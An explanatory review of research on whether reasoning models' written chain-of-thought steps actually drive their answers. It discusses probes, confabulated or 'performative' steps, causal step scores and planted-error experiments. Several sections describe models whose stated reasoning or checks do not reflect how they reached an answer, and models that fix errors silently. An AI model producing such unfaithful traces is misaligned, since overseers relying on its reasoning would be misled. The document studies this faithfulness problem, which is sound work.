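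| Event | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | gpt-oss-120b, confident throughout | gpt-oss-120b, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but the table shows roughly a twofold difference. R1 wrote one such step in every 50 when the probe was confident throughout, and one in every 22 otherwise. The comparison group also includes traces without large shifts, such as any in which the probe rose steadily from 85% to 99%.

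If the models' overall rates, 0.038 for R1 and 0.089 for gpt-oss-120b, were calculated across all steps, then roughly 15% of R1's events and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's fell in the confident traces. Most events happened in the other traces, largely because those traces contained most of the steps.

A twofold difference is still evidence against the simplest version of the habit theory, in which a model writes "wait" at the same rate whatever the question. It is weaker evidence that the reconsiderations change what the model does next. Hard questions could both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more hesitant wording, if the model has learned that people hesitate more over hard questions. "Wait" would then be more common on hard questions without helping the model answer them.

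The timing of "wait" could help show whether the word reflects a change that has already happened inside the model or helps cause it. In the first case, "wait" should come after a jump in the probe's reading, and in the second, before it. Boppana and colleagues counted a jump when the top answer's probability changed by 20% between consecutive steps, then looked for reconsiderations in the next ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a jump as in stretches without one, but the pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond.

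Boppana and colleagues report that, for gpt-oss-120b, these events tended to come before jumps on both benchmarks. But their appendix gives the opposite order for the same model on MMLU, where a reconsideration followed 59% of jumps but appeared in only 35% of the windows without a jump. The results changed considerably with the window length and the size of the jump, and they conclude that no simple local pattern holds. I wouldn't rely on either order. Each step is a whole paragraph, so when a "wait" and a jump fall in the same paragraph, the method can't show which came first.

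### Steps on which the answer doesn't move

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, reach a harsher conclusion across nine open models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its activations partway through a trace, rather than a trained probe. They counted the model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatch events, they call 58.0% confabulated steps, which they interpret as reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer.

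Li and colleagues examined 314 traces containing 1,704 of these steps. The committed answer did not change during any of them, and its probability moved by less than 0.001 on 90.1% of the steps. They argue that real verification would have led to a revision at least occasionally.

The selection criteria undercut this argument. A step counts as confabulated only if the probability changed by less than 0.02 and the lens and the text didn't match. After a change that small, an answer that started above 0.52 is still above 0.5, so no other answer can overtake it, and the average probability in this sample was 0.851. If a model had switched answers during a step, the probability would have moved, and the step would have gone into another category, such as "hidden reasoning" (a large jump with no matching change in the text), which made up 19.9% of the events. So the 100% stability follows largely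 from the definition. The 90.1% figure is more informative because the selection allowed changes twenty times larger, though a probability close to 1 has little room to move.

The mismatch condition matters even more for announced checks. Once the correct answer has appeared in the text, a committed model counts as matching, so its later steps can't qualify. This method would leave out "Wait, let me check" in the divisor trace because it comes after the first "24". The committed steps in the sample should therefore mostly come before the model writes the right answer. In those steps, the model is spelling out the derivation of a result that is already available, rather than rechecking a result.

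The opposite mismatch can also occur, where the text contains the answer while the lens reading is low. Li and colleagues estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces where the lens did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text did. It is therefore unclear how much of the 58.0% came after the model had committed to an answer.

Their interventions are better evidence. In 1,733 traces, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. On PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark built on invented words, the replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

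In a separate test, Li and colleagues cut traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut a step or two away. However, they had picked the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, which favours that cut. The advantage was 8.0 points on a logical deduction task and about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. They suggest that cutting the trace on the harder benchmarks removes real computation. This agrees with the split between recall and multi-step problems in *Reasoning Theater*.

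### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the rest of a trace doesn't change the answer, a system could stop generating once the probe reaches a set confidence level. Boppana and colleagues tried this with R1, using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. These savings differ from the maximums in their abstract, which are 80% and 30% respectively "with similar accuracy".

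The denominator matters here, as it did for counting, because the 97% is a share of the full traces' accuracy. If the full traces are right on 90% of questions, keeping 97% of that accuracy gives 87.3%, so the error rate rises from 10% to 12.7%. The text after the stopping point would then use two thirds of the tokens to remove a net fifth or so of the errors.

Scalena and colleagues test for commitment more directly. Their probe classifies each sentence by whether the model at that point has no confident guess, a guess it will later drop, or its final one, rather than predicting the answer itself. On MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence labeled final saved a median of 35% to 55% of the tokens, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy. The probe gave this label before the model had settled on its final answer in 2% to 16% of the MATH-500 traces, and in up to 21% on other benchmarks.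 Activations evidently carry some information about whether a guess will last, but not enough to rule out stopping on one the model would have dropped.

### What a decoded answer leaves open

A probe can predict an answer without detecting a decision, because it may instead be picking up the option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined this possibility in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and read its activations just before it first named a wrong one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time. One trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%.

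Li and colleagues give an example of the same problem. On one MATH-500 question, the lens gave 16 a probability of zero after the step where the model derived it, then 1 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16.

This doesn't explain the results on MMLU, where Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, using an attention probe over the whole trace so far. The probe decoded the final answer at 63 points above baseline, compared with 23 for the next letter. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the figure for the final answer was 40 points. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so it isn't yet known why the final answer was the easier one to decode here and the harder one there. A weaker probe, limited to 64 tokens, found almost nothing a quarter of the way through traces from the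 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, so failing to decode an answer doesn't prove that the model is still undecided.

Information can also be readable from a model's activations without the model using it as expected. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that could read the carries in addition problems from Olmo-3's activations. He then replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, this never produced the answer that the changed carry should have given, though he may have intervened in the wrong place. Cox and colleagues had more success with small instruction-tuned models, whose answers often flipped when activations were pushed along the probe's direction, but flips were rare when they tried this on a reasoning model.

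A model that has an answer early may still change it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in activations instead of text, distinguishes whether an answer is available from whether it is stable, and the same distinction applies to written traces. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probes of Cox and colleagues scored at least 0.988 before any reasoning. Yet when they supplied reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model switched more than half the time. Supplied arguments differ from errors a model finds for itself, but the result shows that a model can change its answer even when probes can read that answer almost perfectly beforehand.

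Models also abandon such answers without outside help. Boppana and colleagues describe an R1 trace about the output of a line of Python code. The probe reached 90% for the option that follows Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model addressed the fact that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping at 90% would have given the wrong answer. In many of the traces Scalena and colleagues studied, the model likewise made one or more confident guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, and later replaced them.

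Because a model sometimes replaces a confident guess, researchers can identify when it settled on its final answer only in hindsight. Any check that overturns a confident guess therefore counts as coming before that point. Claims about the text after it cover only checks that confirmed the answer and checks that did nothing, and decoding can't tell the two apart. If a probe already gives 24 a probability of 0.97 when the model first writes it, a real recalculation can hardly raise that probability, so the reading would look much the same if the model had only copied the 24.

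## Altering a step and measuring the effect on the answer

To find out whether a model recalculated the 24 or copied it, an experimenter can change the numbers in the check and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues altered single sentences this way in short reasoning, and *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the much longer traces of reasoning models. The paper gives each sentence a True-Thinking Score, which measures how much the answer depends on that sentence.

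### How the score works

To test a sentence in a trace, Zhao and colleagues apply forced answering right after it, using the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the reference answer. The reference answer is whatever the model answers after its complete trace, right or wrong. They then alter the sentence and measure again. If the sentence contains numbers, they add small random nonzero offsets between −3 and 3 to them, so "12 · 2 = 24" might become "13 · 4 = 22". If it has no numbers, they delete it.

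They then repeat both measurements after altering the numbers in all the sentences before s, which they call its context. This gives two differences:

necessity = P(reference answer | intact context, s) − P(reference answer | intact context, altered s)

sufficiency = P(reference answer | altered context, s) − P(reference answer | altered context, altered s)

score = ½ · (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

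Necessity measures how much the model moves away from its answer when only this sentence is wrong. Sufficiency measures how much the sentence can move the model toward the answer when the text before it is unreliable. The score uses absolute values because a sentence that pushes the model away from its eventual answer was still used by the model.

Here are some made-up numbers for the check in the divisor trace.

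| Sentences before the check | Probability of 24, check intact | Probability of 24, check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16, which is high compared with scores from real traces. Testing only for necessity would give 0.02 and make the check look nearly useless.

### Redundancy

Necessity is low in this example because the trace already contains the answer. If someone alters the check, the model can still read the earlier "24" or multiply 4, 3 and 2 again. When the earlier numbers are wrong, only the check contains the right ones, so its effect on the answer becomes visible.

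Long traces repeat themselves a lot, so altering one step often leaves the answer unchanged. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four ways of intervening on a single step, including deleting it, while leaving the rest of the chain alone. In the vast majority of cases, none of them meaningfully affected whether the chain still led to the answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

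The True-Thinking Score accounts for only some of this redundancy. Suppose an answer is the product of two intermediate results, A and B, and the trace states A twice. Altering the second statement of A doesn't change the answer while the context is intact, because the first statement is still there. When the context is altered, B is wrong, so the correct A isn't enough to reach the answer. The measured effect is therefore near zero in both contexts, even if the model normally reads A from the second statement. The question is another source of redundancy, because the experimenters never alter it and the model may be able to solve the problem again from there.

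### Scores on real traces

The paper's 2026 revision covers eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering each one changed the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, and some were checks.

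On AIME problems, steps from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged a score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

These shares don't directly measure how much of its own reasoning a model ignores. A model that restates every result three times will have more low-scoring sentences than one that states each result once, even if both make equal use of what they've written. Low scores could also come from easy questions where the model settled on an answer early.

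Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the low-scoring sentences matter as a group. They deleted part of each of Nemotron3-Super-120B's MATH traces and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy largely held when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences. This is better evidence than the individual scores, because sentences that can substitute for each other would each score low even though deleting all of them would reduce accuracy.

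They then fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of these shortened traces. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 76% to 87%. They report that this shortened the model's reasoning on MATH by 66%, but their table shows a fall from 732 tokens to 488, or about 33%. The 66% appears to be the share of tokens that remained. Reasoning on GSM8K became 20% shorter.

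### Checks that the model ignores

One low-scoring check comes from a problem about cutting the corners off a square to make a regular octagon. The model has already found a side length of 4.14 inches when it writes "Wait", calculates 10√2 − 10 to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. The check may have had no effect on the answer, but we'd expect a low necessity score even if it did, because the check repeats a number that appears just before it.

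Another example is harder to interpret. Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the probability of cot x by about 6 × 10⁻¹² when the context was intact and by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when the context was altered too. Two explanations for the tiny second change would give the same score. The model may still get cot x from the question, so that its probability stays near 1 whatever the check contains, or the altered context may make cot x so unlikely that its probability stays near 0 even with the check intact.

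Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases where the model clearly failed to use a check. They altered the numbers before a low-scoring check, left the correct check intact, and kept the cases where the model gave a wrong answer. Each time, the model answered from the faulty text even though a correct recalculation followed it.

They then tried to make the model use the check by changing its activations. They averaged the activations of sentences that scored at least 0.9, subtracted the average for sentences that scored 0, and called the result the TrueThinking direction. Adding this vector to the tokens of the ignored check at one layer recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases at best. These cases were all selected failures, so the 51% doesn't measure how often models ignore a correct check.

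Zhao and colleagues' tests on altered steps help show what the direction does. They ran the tests on three distilled or small reasoning models, using three sets of competition problems, and report results for the best layer.

- When the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, adding the direction to that step made the answer wrong in 14.0% to 59.5% of cases. A random vector of the same size did so in 1.5% to 21.5%.
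- When an altered step had misled the model, subtracting the direction made the answer right in 35.3% to 91.2% of cases. A random vector did so in 20.6% to 76.5%.

The first result is fairly good evidence that the direction affects whether a model uses a step. The second result is weaker evidence, because random disturbance alone corrected many of the answers. The 51% for ignored checks needs the same caution, because all of those answers were wrong to begin with, so steering could only improve them.

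The test also counts any wrong answer, although if steering makes a model rely on "12 · 2 = 26", it should answer 26. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. Each of its interventions has a known target answer, and a step counts as used only if the model switches to that answer.

Even so, the steering results support measuring sufficiency. When Zhao and colleagues picked the sentences by necessity alone, steering with the resulting direction changed 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in the two tests on MATH, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% when they used the full score.

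### When the last stated answer decides

Altering a step can change the answer for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* tests this on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When the last third of a solution contained errors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. This difference is not enough to conclude that the last steps matter most to the reasoning.

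But the last third also contains the answer line. Without that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76. The 76-point drop had mostly measured where the answer was written. The largest drop, 6.3 points, now came from errors in the middle. This reversal came from re-running the method of Lanham and colleagues on a newer model, so it doesn't show that their results were wrong.

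A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of problems each model answered correctly.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 98.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Bad reasoning has little effect on accuracy when the stated answer is right. But when the stated answer is wrong, good reasoning raises accuracy by 31 to 38 points, so the models make some use of the reasoning when it conflicts with the stated answer.

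The effect also depends on where the wrong answer appears. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question. The effect tends to weaken in larger models. With the wrong answer at the end, Qwen 2.5 followed it in 6% of cases at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. But two other 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed it in 30% and 48% of cases.

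This is a serious problem for tests of announced checks, because a check usually ends by restating the answer. Suppose someone changes the divisor check to end in "12 · 2 = 26. Yes, 26", and the model answers 26. It may have relied on the calculation or copied the last number it saw. A better test would change the working and the stated result separately. "4 · 3 = 13, and 13 · 2 = 24. Yes, 24" changes only the working, while "4 · 3 = 12, and 12 · 2 = 24. Yes, 26" changes only the result.

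The True-Thinking Score can't make this distinction, because it alters all the numbers in a sentence at once. Some of the highest scores may therefore belong to sentences that only state the answer. That would help explain why later sentences score higher on average, and why deleting high-scoring sentences hurts performance so much. The concern is strongest for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, whose AIME scores Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, because this model followed a wrong answer line in 98% of cases in *The Last Word Often Wins*. It is less clear whether the concern applies to their larger models, which exceed the sizes tested in that paper, or to natural traces, which don't always end in a fixed answer line.

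*The Last Word Often Wins* recommends three controls: checking how often the model can answer from the question alone, recording where the text states the answer, and introducing errors at the start, middle and end. The wording of the replacement text can also change the output. When one version replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", Phi-3-mini put a minus sign in front of its answer in 58 of 100 cases, although the announced check never took place.

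### What forced answering leaves out

Both methods make the model answer immediately after reading the altered text, instead of letting it continue reasoning as it normally would. This difference matters a lot for checks and plans.

Zhao and colleagues would delete "Wait, let me check", because it contains no numbers, and then ask the model for its answer immediately. The sentence can help only by leading the model to write a check, and the model has no chance to write one before answering. The sentence should therefore score close to zero, even if the check would have corrected the answer. A stated plan such as "I'll factor 360, then add one to each exponent" should also score close to zero, because it helps only if the model goes on to carry it out.

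Early calculations can also score low even when the whole solution depends on them. On a hard problem, a model forced to answer after its first correct step may have a 3% chance of being right, and a 2% chance if that step is altered. This may be another reason later sentences score higher.

Forced answering can also exaggerate a step's importance. A model that would have corrected an altered number two lines later can't do so if the trace is cut first, and its wrong answer is then counted as dependence on the step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoid this by letting the model continue after the error.

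A later measure, from *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026), tries to account for reasoning the model has yet to write. It treats the model's predicted answer as depending on that reasoning and estimates whether the computation behind a step contributes to the prediction. This distinguishes steps that contribute from steps the model writes out even though the information before them already determines the answer.

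### Self-advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, leave the trace unaltered. They let the model continue 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and count how often it reaches the final answer of the original trace. The difference is the step's self-advantage:

A = Q − V

V is the probability of reaching that answer from the text before the step, and Q is the probability after it. Every continuation runs to the end, so effects that appear much later can still be attributed to the step.

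Du and colleagues give an example from a competition geometry problem that the model eventually answered correctly. At one point the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on its probability of reaching that answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

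Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were rare in Qwen3-1.7B, making up 1.8% of steps with its thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. Dividing the number of consequential steps by the number of traces gives about 1.3 per trace with thinking off and 0.8 with it on, a smaller gap because traces are much longer with thinking on. The method also handles gradual progress poorly. In simulations where the probability rose evenly, it wrongly singled out one step in 81% of cases when the rise took five steps and 67% when it took ten.

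In correct answers with thinking off, the steps most likely to be consequential were expressions of doubt and self-checks. With thinking on, they were calculations and expressions of doubt. So although most reconsiderations change little, they are still among the steps most likely to make a real difference.

The method can also show that a check has no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B whether the writers of online posts were in the wrong, sometimes adding that an expert thought they weren't. In one trace with this hint, the model reached the expert's answer, wrote "But I need to make sure", and confirmed it. The probability of that answer was close to 1 throughout. Across 100 posts, 58% of traces without the hint had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of those with it.

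A self-advantage of zero doesn't mean that a step is unnecessary. If the model always factors 360 correctly sooner or later, the sentence containing the factorisation adds nothing to its chance of reaching 24, although no solution of this kind works without it. Du and colleagues show how this relates to leaving a step out. Let π be the probability that the model writes this step at this point, and let Q′ be the average chance of success after the other steps it might have written. Then

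V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′, and therefore Q − Q′ = A / (1 − π)

Suppose a model writes a particular step 95% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time with it (Q) but only 30% of the time without it (Q′). The model's overall success rate, V, is 0.87, so the step's self-advantage, Q − V, is just 0.03, even though the step raises the success rate by 0.60 compared with the alternatives (Q − Q′). A useful check that a model almost always performs would look unimportant for the same reason. Du and colleagues did not measure Q − Q′ directly because it is difficult to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

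A high V at the start also needs careful interpretation. With thinking on, the share of responses in which Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the continuations they counted all include reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably works out the answer, though it may not have the answer at the start.

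### Judging importance from the text

The two checks in the geometry trace seem about equally important from reading them. Du and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could tell such steps apart. They gave language models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and asked them to estimate how much that step had changed the probability of the final answer.

The judges did poorly. The best one, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. Guessing scores about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measurements vary randomly.

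Models fine-tuned for the task did better, mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the limit of about 61%. In responses that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Successful checks would be found in correct responses, where it was much harder to predict from the wording which steps had mattered.

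## Planting errors in the model's own partial trace

Successful checks are hard to study in ordinary traces, partly because most contain no error to catch. Experimenters can plant an error themselves. They take a trace that reached the right answer, cut it off partway through, make one step wrong, and let the model continue from there. Ideally, they also let it continue from an unaltered copy and compare the results to see what the error changed, because a model sometimes writes "wait" or goes wrong without a planted error.

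In the divisor trace, the altered line could read "360 = 2³ · 3³ · 5". A model that relies on this line takes the exponents to be 3, 3 and 1, multiplies 4 · 4 · 2, and answers 32. Multiplying the factors would expose the mistake, since 2³ · 3³ · 5 is 1,080. Here are four ways the model might continue:

| What the model writes next | Outcome | Final answer | Revision marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, that product is 1,080. It should be 3²." | explicit repair | 24 | yes |
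| "So the exponents are 3, 2 and 1." | silent bypass | 24 | no |
| "So the exponents are 3, 3 and 1." | propagation | 32 | no |
| "4 · 4 · 2 = 32. Wait, let me check. 4 · 4 = 16, and 16 · 2 = 32. Yes, 32." | propagation | 32 | yes |

Studies differ in which of these columns they count, so their rates aren't directly comparable. A study that scores final answers counts the first two rows as successes, while one that searches for the word "wait" counts the first and last. In the last row, the check starts from a point after the error, so it confirms a wrong answer.

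### Repairs the text doesn't mention

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied silent recovery before reasoning models were common. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of arithmetic word problems, with 300 correctly solved problems per model and set. They changed one number in each solution and had the model continue. They confirmed by hand that carrying each error forward would lead to a wrong final answer, so a right answer meant the model had recovered. People then read every continuation and labelled a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error before fixing it, or unfaithful if it reached the right answer without comment.

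All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4, explicit recoveries became more common with the larger error and silent ones less common. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase came from silent recoveries. The models also recovered more often when ten letters earlier in the text had been scrambled, as if signs of sloppiness made further mistakes more likely. Asking the models to watch for mistakes had a smaller effect on total recoveries, but it made a larger share of them explicit.

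In a third experiment, with GPT-4 only, Yee and colleagues varied where the correct value could be found:

- A copying error changes a number that the text has already given correctly. In the divisor trace, this would be a correct factorisation followed by "so the exponents are 3, 3 and 1".
- A calculation error changes a number where it first appears, as 3³ does in the altered factorisation.
- A propagated error changes both the first appearance and a later one, so the text agrees with itself.

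GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones. Explicit recoveries fell steeply across the three kinds of error, while silent recoveries changed much less.

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce explicit and silent recoveries, but some of the evidence also fits a single mechanism, in which a model comments only on errors it detects strongly. Larger errors would then turn silent recoveries into explicit ones, as happened in GPT-4. This explanation fits Claude 3 Opus less well, because larger errors slightly reduced its explicit recoveries and sharply increased its silent ones. Either way, counting only announced corrections would miss many of the errors these models recovered from.

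### Harder tasks, more propagation

Jia and Mu ran the procedure on a larger scale and compared tasks of different difficulty. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They started with 7,691 of its correct solutions, each with at least three reasoning steps. On GSM8K they altered a number or swapped an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted one of five kinds of bad argument, such as ruling out the correct option or very confidently asserting a wrong one. They placed the errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each solution and obtained 21,238 labelled continuations.

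| Benchmark | Accuracy with no planted error (%) | Silent bypass (%) | Explicit repair (%) | Propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more often the error carried through to the answer. The three rows mix two kinds of error, but the pattern also holds within one kind. Each of the five bad arguments carried through more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Among 29 MMLU subjects, which share a format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

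To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error, Jia and Mu swapped the kinds of error between the two tasks. Bad arguments propagated in only 6.5% of GSM8K continuations, while altered numbers propagated in 64.5% of those on BBH's multistep arithmetic. They attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But their figures suggest that the kind of error matters a good deal on the hard task. In the original data, bad arguments on multistep arithmetic propagated at most 24.2% of the time, about 40 points less than altered numbers. A model can probably redo a short word problem from the question despite an error in its trace, but in a longer calculation it may have to use the number already there.

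The very high bypass rate on GSM8K doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored its reasoning. Changing "4 · 3 = 12" to "4 + 3 = 12" leaves the 12 intact, so a model that takes the result from that line would still answer correctly. Yee and colleagues ruled out such harmless edits by hand.

The split between silent bypass and explicit repair is also much less certain than the propagation rate. A language model, Claude Haiku, classified the outcomes that simple keyword rules couldn't. When Jia and Mu varied its instructions, the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, and they often chose silent bypass where the published label was explicit repair. The repair rates in the table are therefore probably too high. The two annotators always agreed with each other on which continuations had propagated the error, but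 in one group of BBH continuations they changed 40% from propagation to silent bypass.

Jia and Mu also tested a reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Errors propagated less often, difficulty had less effect, and more of the recoveries were explicit under the original judge instructions. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, although the distilled model was trained to imitate R1's traces and not with reinforcement learning.

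### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

A model may fail to repair an error because it can't recognise the error, or because it doesn't use that ability while it is writing. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested the two abilities separately. They used five distillations of DeepSeek-R1, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and coding questions. Instead of altering one step, they placed a whole passage of bad reasoning at the start of the model's thinking and left the model free to continue. The passages were of four types:

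- An uninformative thought is filler, such as "let me break this down step by step", with no content about the problem.
- An irrelevant thought works on a different question, for example one about photosynthesis inserted into an algebra problem.
- A misdirecting thought solves a slightly changed version of the question. When the question asks for p(8) of a certain polynomial, the thought finds p(6) of a similar one.
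- An incorrect thought addresses the right question but makes mistakes and reaches a wrong answer.

In the first test, the models received a question and a thought and had to classify the thought as helpful or not. They did this well for the first three types of thought, and larger models did it better. But the models struggled with incorrect thoughts, and were much worse at judging these than at solving the same questions from scratch.

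The second test inserted the same thoughts into each model's own thinking. Accuracy fell for every type, most for irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting thoughts. The models could usually identify an irrelevant thought when asked, but tended to continue it when it was part of their own thinking.

The two tests differ in more than where the thought appears. In the first, Yang and colleagues' prompt named the fault to look for, such as whether the thought had solved a different question. They also told the model not to solve the question during classification, which removed the most obvious way to detect an incorrect thought. In the second, nothing prompted the model to look for a fault. Their example of a complete incorrect thought also ends with a boxed final answer, so a model that repeats this answer may be copying the last answer it saw, as models did in *The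 Last Word Often Wins*, without accepting the reasoning behind it.

Larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts, even though they were better at identifying them. Yang and colleagues made these thoughts by keeping only the first 10% of a passage, which usually left little reasoning to discard and plenty of room to start again. Larger models were still more likely to continue with the wrong question. In two other families of reasoning models, larger size also either didn't help or made recovery worse. This may be because larger models are better at continuing whatever text they have, even when it is irrelevant to the question.

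Yang and colleagues also added the cue "But wait, let me think again" after the injected passage. The cue raised accuracy a lot for incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting ones, but only a little for the rest. Even where it helped most, accuracy stayed well below the models' accuracy with no injected thought. The cue should have recovered more of the loss if the models had only lacked a prompt to look again.

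### Whose error it is

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made a closer comparison by keeping the error the same and changing only whose turn in the conversation contained it. In one condition, the wrong solution appeared as the start of the model's own response. In the other, it appeared in the user's message and the model replied. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

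blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model corrects most of these errors when they are the user's.

Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into the solution to each GSM8K problem. The third has mistakes that language models had made on harder mathematics problems. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of problems these models answered correctly. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in the model's own output.

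| Errors | User's error (%) | Model's own error (%) | Own error, then "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistakes made by language models | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 91.6% of the GPT-4.1 mistakes in its own output and 88.9% of those in the user's message. For mistakes that language models had really made, it corrected 65.6% and 62.5%. Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 84.3% of the errors in its own output with its thinking mode on and 11.7% with it off. An exception was the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation, which corrected 90.6% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 46.2% of those in its own output.

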